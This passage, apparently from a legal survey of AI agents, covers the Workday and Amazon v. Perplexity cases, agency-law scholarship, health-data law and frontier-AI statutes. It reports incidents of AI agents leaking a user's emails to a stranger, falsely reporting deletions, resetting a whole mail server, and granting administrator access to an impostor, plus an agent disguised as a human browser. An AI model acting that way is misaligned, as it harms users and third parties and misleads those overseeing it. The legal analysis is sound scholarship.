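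Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let much of the second proceed in July. Employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject. In Lin's view, Workday's software did not just apply the employers' criteria by rote but was "participating in the decisionmaking process". Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes Lin's warning that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut anti-discrimination law. Lin did not need to decide whether software can be an agent, because the alleged agent was Workday itself.

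The ruling ended Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but left his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that exclude a protected group at a higher rate, regardless of intent. Suppose a screening tool passes 30 of every 100 applicants under 40 and 18 of every 100 older ones. The older applicants would not have to prove intent to exclude them, but the gap alone would not settle the case, because Workday could still try to justify the criteria.

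Workday's customers can't see how its tools reach their recommendations, so it's hard to say they control the work. Chang answers that they keep the right to control it, because they can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results and override individual rejections. A principal who rarely uses such a right still has it. This argument is slightly too broad, since almost any customer can cancel a contract, and that doesn't make an electricity supplier an agent. Chang therefore also relies on what the employer delegated, so that a company that scores and rejects applicants is an agent, but one that supplies only a database of applications is not. Cases between these two are harder, such as a tool that ranks applicants by criteria the employer wrote.

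Workday has also argued that recent changes in federal policy undermine the case. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025, and that April the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority. Chang replies that Mobley's agency theory never depended on the commission. When Congress leaves a word like "agent" undefined, courts give it its ordinary meaning in agency law, and an order to federal agencies does not stop private people from suing.

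In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants across the country to pursue the age claim together. Workday had disclosed that its tools processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 the company argued, as two federal appeals courts have held, that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Lin rejected the argument, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately.

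On 22 June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin rejected this, relying on a 2023 decision in which California's highest court held that an employer's agent is directly responsible for what it does on the employer's behalf. Nobody has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

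Under this ruling, developers of hiring tools can't leave testing for bias to their customers. They would need to compare rejection rates between groups and keep records of how each version scored applicants. But the ruling depends on two words that extend the statute to an employer's agents. Most laws don't cover a regulated company's agents in this way, although a legislature could add the same words to a lending or housing law to cover software suppliers there too.

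### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes the web browser Comet. Comet's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. When the customer asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to navigate next. The customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon directly, but Perplexity's servers never do.

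Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon says Comet posed as a person using Google Chrome (Courthouse News). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

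On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the main issue was whether a customer's permission was enough. Chesney thought it probably was not, because Amazon had refused permission. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect. A three-judge panel of that court vacated the order on 4 August.

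Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to show under the CFAA: that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not reach the question of permission, on which Judge Chesney had decided the case.

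The judges reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that Perplexity's servers had only communicated with the customer's machine. They rejected Amazon's argument that Perplexity had entered by means of the Assistant. The act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the panel wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer had therefore entered, with the tool's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

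The act is also a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting the judges' interpretation, welcomed the result as legally and technically correct.

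The Ninth Circuit panel limited its decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The panel was also only predicting, on an early record, that Amazon would lose on these two claims. The result might change if a company's own servers contacted the website, or if the company had more control over its AI agent.

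This makes liability depend on engineering that customers can't see. An assistant that runs in the customer's browser and one that runs in a data centre could place the same order, but only the second might expose its developer to an anti-hacking claim. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, therefore recommends that developers avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents visit. But sending the traffic through customers' machines doesn't make an agent safer, and it makes it harder for websites to tell the agent from a person.

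Amazon could still argue that Perplexity interfered with its servers, induced customers to break their agreements with Amazon, or got around technical barriers in breach of copyright law. A contract claim is the most obvious option, and the panel noted that its ruling does not stop Amazon from enforcing its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, hiQ Labs, a data company that had copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal under the same anti-hacking law. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment against hiQ that included $500,000 in damages.

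According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity Dispute Raises Questions Over AI Agent Liability*, a contract claim against Perplexity has a weakness because Amazon's rules about AI agents address the customers who use them, not the companies that make them. Enforcing the rules could therefore mean suing shoppers. Eric Goldman, who commented on McCarthy's article, raises the same worry about where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. He also expects courts to examine how much a provider does to help its users, and thinks a provider that does too much could become the responsible party, though nobody knows how much help that would take.

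Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back before the trial court.

In both the Workday and Perplexity cases, a company's computers worked out what to do next, but the Workday court attributed the result to the company and the Perplexity court attributed it to the customer. The statutes explain much of the difference. Title VII applies to anyone who takes part in hiring as an employer's agent, while the anti-hacking law applies to whoever enters a computer. Neither court decided whether Perplexity is its customers' agent under agency law. If it is, it would owe them loyalty and care, even though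 it did not "access" anything under the anti-hacking law.

### How far agency law can help

Few scholars think today's software is a legal agent in its own right, but scholars disagree about how much of agency law is still useful.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares AI agents with human agents mainly to diagnose problems. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, the instruction doesn't settle which methods are acceptable, when the agent should check with the user, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Lawyers and economists have long studied these problems in human agents, who know more about the work than the people they act for and may want different things.

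Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work as well on software. Principals can offer human agents incentives, such as a commission, but software has no use for money. They can monitor human agents, but a manager who can review a human buyer's 10 orders a day can't review an AI agent's 10,000 an hour, or follow reasoning that nobody can interpret. They can also sue, but the threat of a lawsuit deters only those with something to lose. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity (taking account of people other than the user), visibility into what AI agents do, and liability.

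Riedl and Desai are more optimistic, partly because they rely less on the law. Online shops already check customers' identities and ability to pay, and an AI agent's attempt to spend more than the card's limit will fail. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the bank can often reverse the payment. In their later article, Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, not a set of rules to impose on programs. They expect much of the protection to come from application programming interfaces (APIs), the formal channels one company's software uses to send requests to another's.

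The Perplexity case shows a weakness in this argument. The Assistant used Amazon's ordinary web pages, as a person would, so Amazon could not count on a formal channel to identify it. Card limits also stop only the largest mistakes, since they would block a $50,000 order from most people's accounts but not one for $900.

Developers currently train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that none of these is the same as loyalty, and they want developers to train for loyalty and disclosure too. An assistant told to buy a record player for under $500 could be helpful and still choose one at $450 over an identical one at $425 because the more expensive seller had a deal with the company running the assistant. It could also make that choice without a deal, if its training led it to prefer a seller that campaigns against animal cruelty.

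Better training would not settle who should count as the principal. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, who have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Agency law can handle an agent with two principals if both know about the arrangement and consent, but it has no good way to deal with a principal that stays hidden and shapes the agent's behaviour before the user gives an instruction. Training can't remove this influence, because training is one of the ways developers exert it. Lee proposes adapting the existing tools of agency law instead of abandoning them.

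Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, take the four duties in turn and argue that current systems can't perform any of them. Much of their most vivid evidence comes from incidents that Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026:

- **Loyalty:** an AI agent disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than its owner presented the request as urgent.
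- **Disclosure:** an AI agent reported that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file, but they remained in the current session.
- **Care:** an AI agent reset an entire mail server in order to delete one email.
- **Obedience:** a false display name was enough to get administrator access from an AI agent, which could not tell its owner from a stranger.

Other research that Cheong and colleagues cite found that the cost of the same coding task could vary thirtyfold between runs of the same model. An agent whose costs vary this much can't give its principal the reliable estimate expected of a builder.

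These examples are good reasons to limit what people entrust to AI agents, but they don't show that agency law can't apply. An incompetent estate agent is still an agent, and the duty of care exists because some agents are incompetent. AI agents may also become more reliable with each new model. The paper's argument about accountability is stronger, because the threat of liability helps keep human agents honest but does not deter software. Cheong and colleagues add that complete loyalty to the user would be dangerous, since it could mean ignoring the developer's safety limits.

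They would therefore divide the duties among the companies involved, as American investment law does among advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets. Where a company holds the evidence, they would consider requiring it to prove that it was not responsible. The EU's new product liability directive does something similar for injuries, but their rule would also have to cover financial losses to help most people whose AI agents overspend.

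### What developers would have to build

No American court has set design rules for AI agents based on agency law, but how the law treats human agents suggests what a careful company would do.

An AI agent needs clearly defined authority, with limits that the system enforces. The instruction "Buy groceries" doesn't specify how much to spend, which shops to use, or what to do when eggs cost three times the usual price. A company can ask for a spending limit and a list of permitted websites, then have the payment system block any purchase outside them, so that a model's mistake can't override the limits.

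Asking a user to confirm a purchase serves the same purpose as a human agent's phone call to check. Users' attention fades, as it does in other kinds of supervision, so asking about one $300 order may be better than asking about 40 small ones. The request should give the price, the seller, any commission and the reason for the choice. Desai and Riedl favour explanations that reach users in time to stop a mistake, and ones that help them undo it.

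Identification protects the people and businesses that an AI agent deals with. A restaurant that wants to refuse bots that resell its tables, but still accept a booking from a regular customer's assistant, can do so only if the assistant reveals whom it represents. Developers have a reason to resist identification, because a website that can recognise an AI agent can also block it to protect its own advertising or sales. Perplexity's refusal to label its traffic was an example of this resistance. A rule that required agents to identify themselves would be fairer if it also limited a website's freedom to turn them away, but agency law generally lets outsiders refuse to deal with an agent.

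To decide who pays, a court would need the log of the user's instructions and the system's actions that Yao's test relies on, as well as a record of any instructions the deployer and developer had added. Cheong and colleagues point out that companies mostly record data for debugging, which may not include this information. The logs must also come from the surrounding system, because a model's own account of its reasons is unreliable.

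### The unwanted order under agency law

Without being asked, the health assistant placed a $900 order at a pharmacy that bars bots. Suppose the assistant runs on the company's servers and used the login and card details the user had saved there. If software is only the user's tool, the order probably counts as the user's. If the company is the user's agent, the first question is whether the company had authority to place the order.

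The assistant had no actual authority, because the user had not requested anything. Apparent authority is harder to judge. If the user had let the assistant reorder medicine from this pharmacy for months, the pharmacy could reasonably treat one more order as genuine. If this was the first order, the pharmacy would have to rely on the fact that the user had handed over the login and card. It could hardly claim to have trusted the assistant, since it thought it was dealing with the user in person.

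If the user has to pay the pharmacy, the company would owe the user the $900, as a human agent would. If the user had asked for a refill costing up to $100, the company would owe $800. If the user does not have to pay, the pharmacy could claim its loss from the company, which had acted as though it had authority. Either way the company would pay, which is sensible because it could have prevented the order. Its terms of service will probably deny that it is anyone's agent. A court could disregard that denial if the four elements were present, although a clause limiting damages might survive.

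In practice, the user would probably ask the bank to reverse the charge. The pharmacy could then be left without its money and with a package to recover, which would give it more reason to pursue the company.

The intrusion into the pharmacy's website is a separate wrong. The company could not safely rely on the Perplexity decision, because this assistant contacted the website from the company's own servers and no user had directed it there. But the anti-hacking law requires at least $5,000 of loss in a year, so the pharmacy would probably need evidence of many such visits. A claim under the website's terms of service would also be difficult, because it was the user who had agreed to those terms, and the user did nothing.

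The developer of the underlying model has no clear role under agency law. If a fault in the model caused the order, neither the user nor the pharmacy would have an obvious claim against the developer under that law. As with the medicine error, the company would depend on its contract with the developer to recover its losses, and it would need a log showing that neither a user's request nor its own instructions had prompted the order.

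## From 2025: AI companies as covered entities

Agency law can settle who pays for an unwanted order only after someone has placed it, and only if a court finds that one party was acting for another. Legislators can avoid both conditions by defining a class of organisations in a statute, known as covered entities, and giving every member duties that apply all the time. Since 2025, the European Union, California and New York have regulated the companies that develop the largest AI models this way. An organisation just outside the definition has none of these duties, even if it holds the same information or creates the same danger.

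### Who must follow HIPAA

The best-known American example is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. According to HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, the act's rules apply to health-care providers, health plans such as insurers, and clearinghouses, which convert health data into standard formats. A provider is covered only if it sends certain information electronically, such as insurance claims, so a therapist who never bills an insurer may fall outside the act.

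The rules also bind a covered entity's "business associates", the companies that handle health information on its behalf. CMS's *Are You a Covered Entity?* gives the example of a firm that helps an insurer process claims. The covered entity and the associate must sign a contract that requires the associate to protect the information, and HHS can penalise the associate directly. An AI developer that summarises patient records for a hospital is a business associate.

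Under HIPAA, a covered entity may use health records to treat patients, collect payment and run its own operations, but it generally needs a patient's written authorisation to sell them or use them for marketing. It must assess its security risks, limit which staff can see the records, let patients read them, and tell patients about a breach within 60 days. Officials can investigate and fine an organisation before any patient suffers harm, but patients cannot sue under the law.

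Under guidance from HHS, HIPAA no longer protects information that a hospital sends, at the patient's request, to an app whose maker is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The hospital generally can't refuse to send it, even if the app stores data unencrypted or will share it for research. A chatbot's developer must follow HIPAA if a hospital provides the chatbot to its patients, but not if a patient picks the same chatbot from an app store and gives it the same records.

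Patients may also hand over more than a doctor would. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?*, the law professor Glenn Cohen points out that a doctor who refers someone with a breast mass to a surgeon sends the scans and the relevant history, but not a ten-year-old psychiatric record. People who upload their whole file would include that record.

### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and fitness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), over 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health every week. IAPP's *The health AI agent rush* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity had launched their own health products by late March.

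HIPAA does not apply to the consumer service, because OpenAI is not a covered entity and users supply the records themselves. According to its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers no business associate agreement for the service and refers hospitals and clinicians to separate products that support HIPAA compliance. OpenAI can therefore be a business associate for software it sells to hospitals while remaining an ordinary technology company for patients who use the consumer service.

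This leaves users relying mainly on OpenAI's own promises, which changed during 2026. In January, OpenAI kept Health in a separate space and promised that nothing from it would reach a user's other chats. But more than 70% of health conversations among people with access to Health took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. When OpenAI opened the service to American adults in July, it let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on the records, or on conversations that used them, regardless of the user's settings.

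OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, keeps that promise for the records but not for the conversations. OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the records to improve its models, though users can turn this off. The July promise not to target advertisements also covered those conversations, but the November wording mentions only the synced data. OpenAI still promises not to sell users' personal data.

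Sara Geoghegan, a privacy lawyer, had warned about this the day after the January launch. EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quotes her view that ChatGPT is bound only by "its own disclosures and promises", which the company can change at any time. Cohen adds that some companies have tried to apply new terms to data they already held, as 23andMe did with genetic data. Users have some protection, because the FTC could treat a broken promise as deceptive. Hospital patients have more, because a hospital needs each patient's authorisation to sell their records and can't change that by rewriting its privacy notice.

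### California's deemed providers

California has closed part of this gap with a deeming provision in its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. According to the text on FindLaw, a business that offers consumers software designed to store medical information, so that they can manage that information or treat a condition, "shall be deemed to be a provider of health care". The legislature adopted this legal fiction to give app makers a doctor's duty of confidentiality. The same section covers online services for mental and reproductive health, and some cannabis businesses that handle patients' identification cards.

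The drafters also stated how far the fiction extends, which the British tax law on divers had failed to do. A deemed provider counts as a provider only under this act, not under other laws, even those that borrow the act's definitions. The clause therefore doesn't require an app maker to hold a medical licence or give a patient grounds to sue for malpractice.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a provider may not intentionally share medical information, sell it, or use it for marketing when doing so is unnecessary to the patient's care, unless the patient or another law allows it. If a company negligently releases a person's information, that person can claim $1,000 without proving any loss.

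ChatGPT's Health feature seems to fit the definition, because it stores test results and prescriptions so that users can manage them. OpenAI's November notice mentions the health-data laws of Washington and Nevada but not the California act. The clause is harder to apply to a general chatbot when someone merely describes a rash, since its developer did not design it to store medical information. For mental health services, the definition in FindLaw's text depends partly on whether the service "markets itself" as facilitating mental health care, so a company may be able to avoid the category by advertising its chatbot as a friend.

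### Breach notices and data brokers

The Federal Trade Commission's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) covers some companies that HIPAA does not. It applies to companies that offer personal health records, which are electronic records that an individual controls and that can draw on several sources. Even a simple app can qualify. The FTC gives the example of an app that takes blood sugar readings from the user and dates from the phone's calendar. The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks the rule may apply to health chatbots.

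Under this rule, a breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosure as well as a hack. The FTC alleged that GoodRx, which sells discounts on prescription medicines, sent details of its users' medicines and conditions to advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google between 2017 and 2020, despite promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. The maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, paid $100,000 over similar allegations.

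The FTC does not accept "burying disclosures in lengthy privacy policies" as a way to obtain permission. But the rule only requires a company to notify people, so a company that shares data without permission complies if it promptly tells everyone affected, although it may have broken the general ban on deceptive and unfair practices.

In June 2026 Representative Mary Gay Scanlon and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed banning some of this trade. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit data brokers from selling or transferring health and location data, and prohibit anyone else from supplying brokers with it. "Health data" would include what people type into AI systems when they look for health information. The FTC, state attorneys general and affected individuals could all sue. The maximum penalty would be 15% of the parent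 company's revenue for the previous year, so a company whose parent had $1 billion in revenue could owe $150 million, or 100 times what GoodRx paid. Scanlon's *Scanlon, Warren Introduce Legislation* connects the bill to abortion as well as AI, because brokers have sold the locations of people visiting clinics. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026), went to committee in July.

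The bill defines a data broker as a company that sells or otherwise provides, for payment, data that it did not collect directly from the people concerned. An AI company would break the law by passing its users' health questions to a broker, but not by using them to choose its own advertisements. A disclosure would also be lawful if it had valid authorisation or complied with HIPAA.

### Extending HIPAA's aims

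Henry Bair, a doctor training in ophthalmology, opposes adding chatbots to HIPAA's list of covered entities, which is the obvious reform because the law already protects medical records. In an essay that Awesome Capital reposted as *The Most Honest Health Conversations May Be Those the Law Doesn't Protect* (2026), he describes a patient who had told ChatGPT about her headaches, her family's history of aneurysms and her fear of dying, which was more than she had ever told a doctor. He cites a poll that found that a third of American adults had used AI for health information in the past year, and that four in ten of those had uploaded personal medical details.

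Bair agrees that the law should protect such conversations, but thinks HIPAA is poorly suited to doing so. Congress designed it in the 1990s for hospitals and insurers, and even they find it complicated. It was not meant for software that infers an illness from how someone writes over several months. Bair would prefer a new federal rule for any platform that receives or generates sensitive health information, whether or not it advertises itself as a health service. The rule would limit other uses of the information, let people delete it, require notice of breaches, and ban targeted advertising without express consent.

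This would remove the incentive to market a health chatbot as something else. But it would also make nearly every general chatbot a covered entity, because people mention their health while asking about recipes and holidays. To comply, a company would have to either scan every conversation for health information or give all conversations the protection that health information requires. The second option is simpler and more private, but it would cost advertising-funded companies more.

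### Chatbots as medical devices

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that health chatbots already fit the legal category of medical devices. Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and many need its permission before sale. OpenAI states that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But the FDA can infer a maker's intention from other evidence, including a product's design and what the maker knows about its customers. Martin and Peile reason that OpenAI knows people will ask about a lingering cough to avoid paying for a doctor, and has not designed the product to stop them.

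The point about customers is too broad on its own, since people also diagnose themselves with search engines and encyclopaedias. The better argument is that the chatbot tailors its answer to the user's own records, which an encyclopaedia can't do. It is uncertain whether the FDA would find that enough, especially for answers that only explain a test result and suggest questions for a doctor.

The category can work for a narrower system. In June 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its AI product, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by a clinician. UpDoc could test its product on that defined task. Because a general chatbot has no defined task, its developer would first have to decide which questions it wanted FDA approval for the chatbot to answer.

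Device regulation would address whether the advice is safe, but would do little to protect the conversations. It could also make it harder for injured patients to win lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. A developer that obtained this approval for a chatbot might defeat many of the product claims described earlier.

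In May 2026 Pennsylvania took another route and sued Character Technologies for practising medicine without a licence, after one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. The state does not have to show that the chatbot injured a patient. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a related claim in *Winters v. OpenAI*, now part of the grouped ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. No court had ruled against Character Technologies on the licensing theory when Manatt Health published its review.

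### When the label exempts

Legislators also use covered-entity status to exempt organisations from other laws. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. The company xAI sued to block it, the US Department of Justice joined the challenge, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a much lighter law on automated decisions. According to Manatt Health, the new law exempts most of what HIPAA-covered entities and their business associates do, but still applies to their decisions about employment and patients' eligibility for financial assistance. It also exempts FDA-regulated medical devices.

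Suppose a hospital and a wellness company outside HIPAA use the same software to decide who gets a scarce appointment. The wellness company must tell people about the automated decision, but the hospital is exempt. HIPAA governs how a hospital handles records and has no rules on whether software ranks patients fairly, so the exemption does more than prevent two laws from imposing the same duty. The Colorado legislature based it on a category that Congress had created for a different purpose. The exemption also covers business associates, so software suppliers have a reason to take on that status and its duties.

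### Laws for frontier developers

Health-care lawmakers could use an existing class, but those who wanted to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models had to define a new one. They defined it mainly by the amount of computation a developer uses for training, counted in single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second would take about 317 years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵. With 10,000 such chips, it would take about 12 days to reach that threshold and 116 days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York.

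California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. These include the risks that a model will help someone make biological weapons or escape its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which product law can easily miss.

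The most unusual part of the law is that a large developer must follow its own framework. The company decides which tests to run and when to withhold a model, but once it has published its rules, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each breach. This makes voluntary commitments legally binding, while giving the company a reason to commit to as little as it can. The public can't sue, although the law protects employees who report dangers.

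New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists the resulting amendments as enacted by April. The amendments removed the prohibition, but developers must report incidents sooner than in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee them.

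The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models and puts extra duties on the providers of those with "systemic risk". These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models against theft. Unlike the American laws, the act requires safety work directly, though providers have considerable choice in how to do it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
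|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Core duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
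| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

### A fiction with an exit

The EU's act puts a model in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. Computation is not the same as capability, so the presumption can be wrong. A Californian app maker can't escape its category by proving that it treats no patients, but an AI provider can contest its classification in the EU. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties remain.

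This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the test results, and lets regulators exclude a harmless model that meets the threshold. The Commission can also add a smaller model with comparable abilities or reach to the class. California's definition allows neither adjustment, so it covers a developer that trains a harmless model with 10²⁶ operations but not one that trains a dangerous model with half as many.

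Legislators accept these errors because computation is easy to count. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, while tests of a model's abilities come later and can miss some of them. Some of the errors arise because technology improves while the threshold stays fixed. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in two years, and would fall below the EU threshold without becoming any safer. The opposite happened in Maas's example of the 1990s export controls on fast computers, where progress pushed ordinary machines above a fixed limit. The Commission can change the EU threshold. In California, an agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

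Training computation also indicates little about how people use a model. Without further training, a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question or by running thousands of copies together. A small model can learn much of a larger one's ability by training on the larger model's answers. Revenue is an imperfect measure too. Under California law, a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework.

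### Evaluators and bank examiners

None of the American laws requires a developer to let outsiders inspect its work. SB 53 makes large developers disclose the extent to which they used independent evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Some companies have given evaluators access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its employees', and compared the six to resident bank examiners.

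Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks, much as METR's staff work at Anthropic. But a bank can't turn its examiners away, because their access comes from statute. The agencies that employ them can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. METR has no such powers, and its access depends on Anthropic's agreement. Its staff could advise Anthropic not to release a model they found dangerous, but couldn't stop the release.

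METR can publish its reports, whereas bank examiners must generally keep their findings confidential, partly because bad news can make depositors withdraw their money. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken its own safety framework, California's attorney general could investigate and seek a penalty under SB 53. New York's new office is closer to a bank supervisor because it is part of the state, but the amended act gives it nothing like an examiner's permanent place inside the company.

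### The chats passed to an advertiser

The health assistant in the opening example passed its users' chats to an advertiser. Suppose 20,000 people were affected, 2,000 of them in California. If a hospital had commissioned the assistant, the company would be a business associate, and HIPAA would require each patient's written authorisation for the disclosure. HIPAA does not apply here because the company offers the assistant directly to the public. Unless a court treats the company as a fiduciary with a duty of confidentiality, its users must rely on other laws.

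The Californian users have the best claim. The company would argue that it built the assistant to answer questions, not to store medical information, but that would be hard to defend if the assistant kept a list of each user's prescriptions. If the company is deemed a provider, the 2,000 users could claim $1,000 each, or $2 million in total, without showing that the advertiser had harmed them.

For the other 18,000, the FTC's breach rule would probably apply if the assistant could combine what they typed with data from another source, such as a pharmacy account. The company would then have to notify all 20,000 users, the FTC, and the news media in any state where the breach affected at least 500 people. The Warren–Scanlon bill would allow the transfer if the advertiser used the chats only to sell its own products, because the advertiser would not be a data broker. If the advertiser resold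 the chats, the company would have supplied a broker and could face the 15% penalty.

The laws for frontier developers would not help any of these users. They don't cover the company, because it trained no model of its own, and the developer's duties concern catastrophes, not privacy. They also wouldn't cover the medicine error, which injured 10 people and cost $4 million, far below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

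To obey the privacy rules, a company must know who receives its users' chats. Recipients can include advertisers and the developer of the underlying model, which receives a user's messages whenever its servers produce the answers. Healthcare Brew reports that Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, may send users' messages to OpenAI and Anthropic to generate responses. Its earlier privacy policy mentioned outside partners without naming those two. After Apple began requiring apps to get explicit permission before sharing personal data with other companies' AI, Slingshot added a notice that names OpenAI and Anthropic and asks for consent.

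## From 2025: legal duties placed on the AI system itself

The laws for frontier developers require companies to test their models but place no duties on the models themselves. If an AI agent defrauds someone, a court can ask whether its user, deployer or developer broke the law but not, strictly speaking, whether the agent did. In 2025 a group of legal scholars proposed giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. Other scholars want to hold people responsible for what an agent does without giving the agent any legal status, and a few are asking whether some future systems should be legal persons.

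### Why software can't break the law

Only legal persons can have legal duties, and software is not a legal person. In 2014 a New York court noted that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., *Law-Following AI*, 2025). In 2026 the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, not a person. Telling an AI agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to, because no law applies to either. O'Keefe calls this the "law-grounding problem" in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025).

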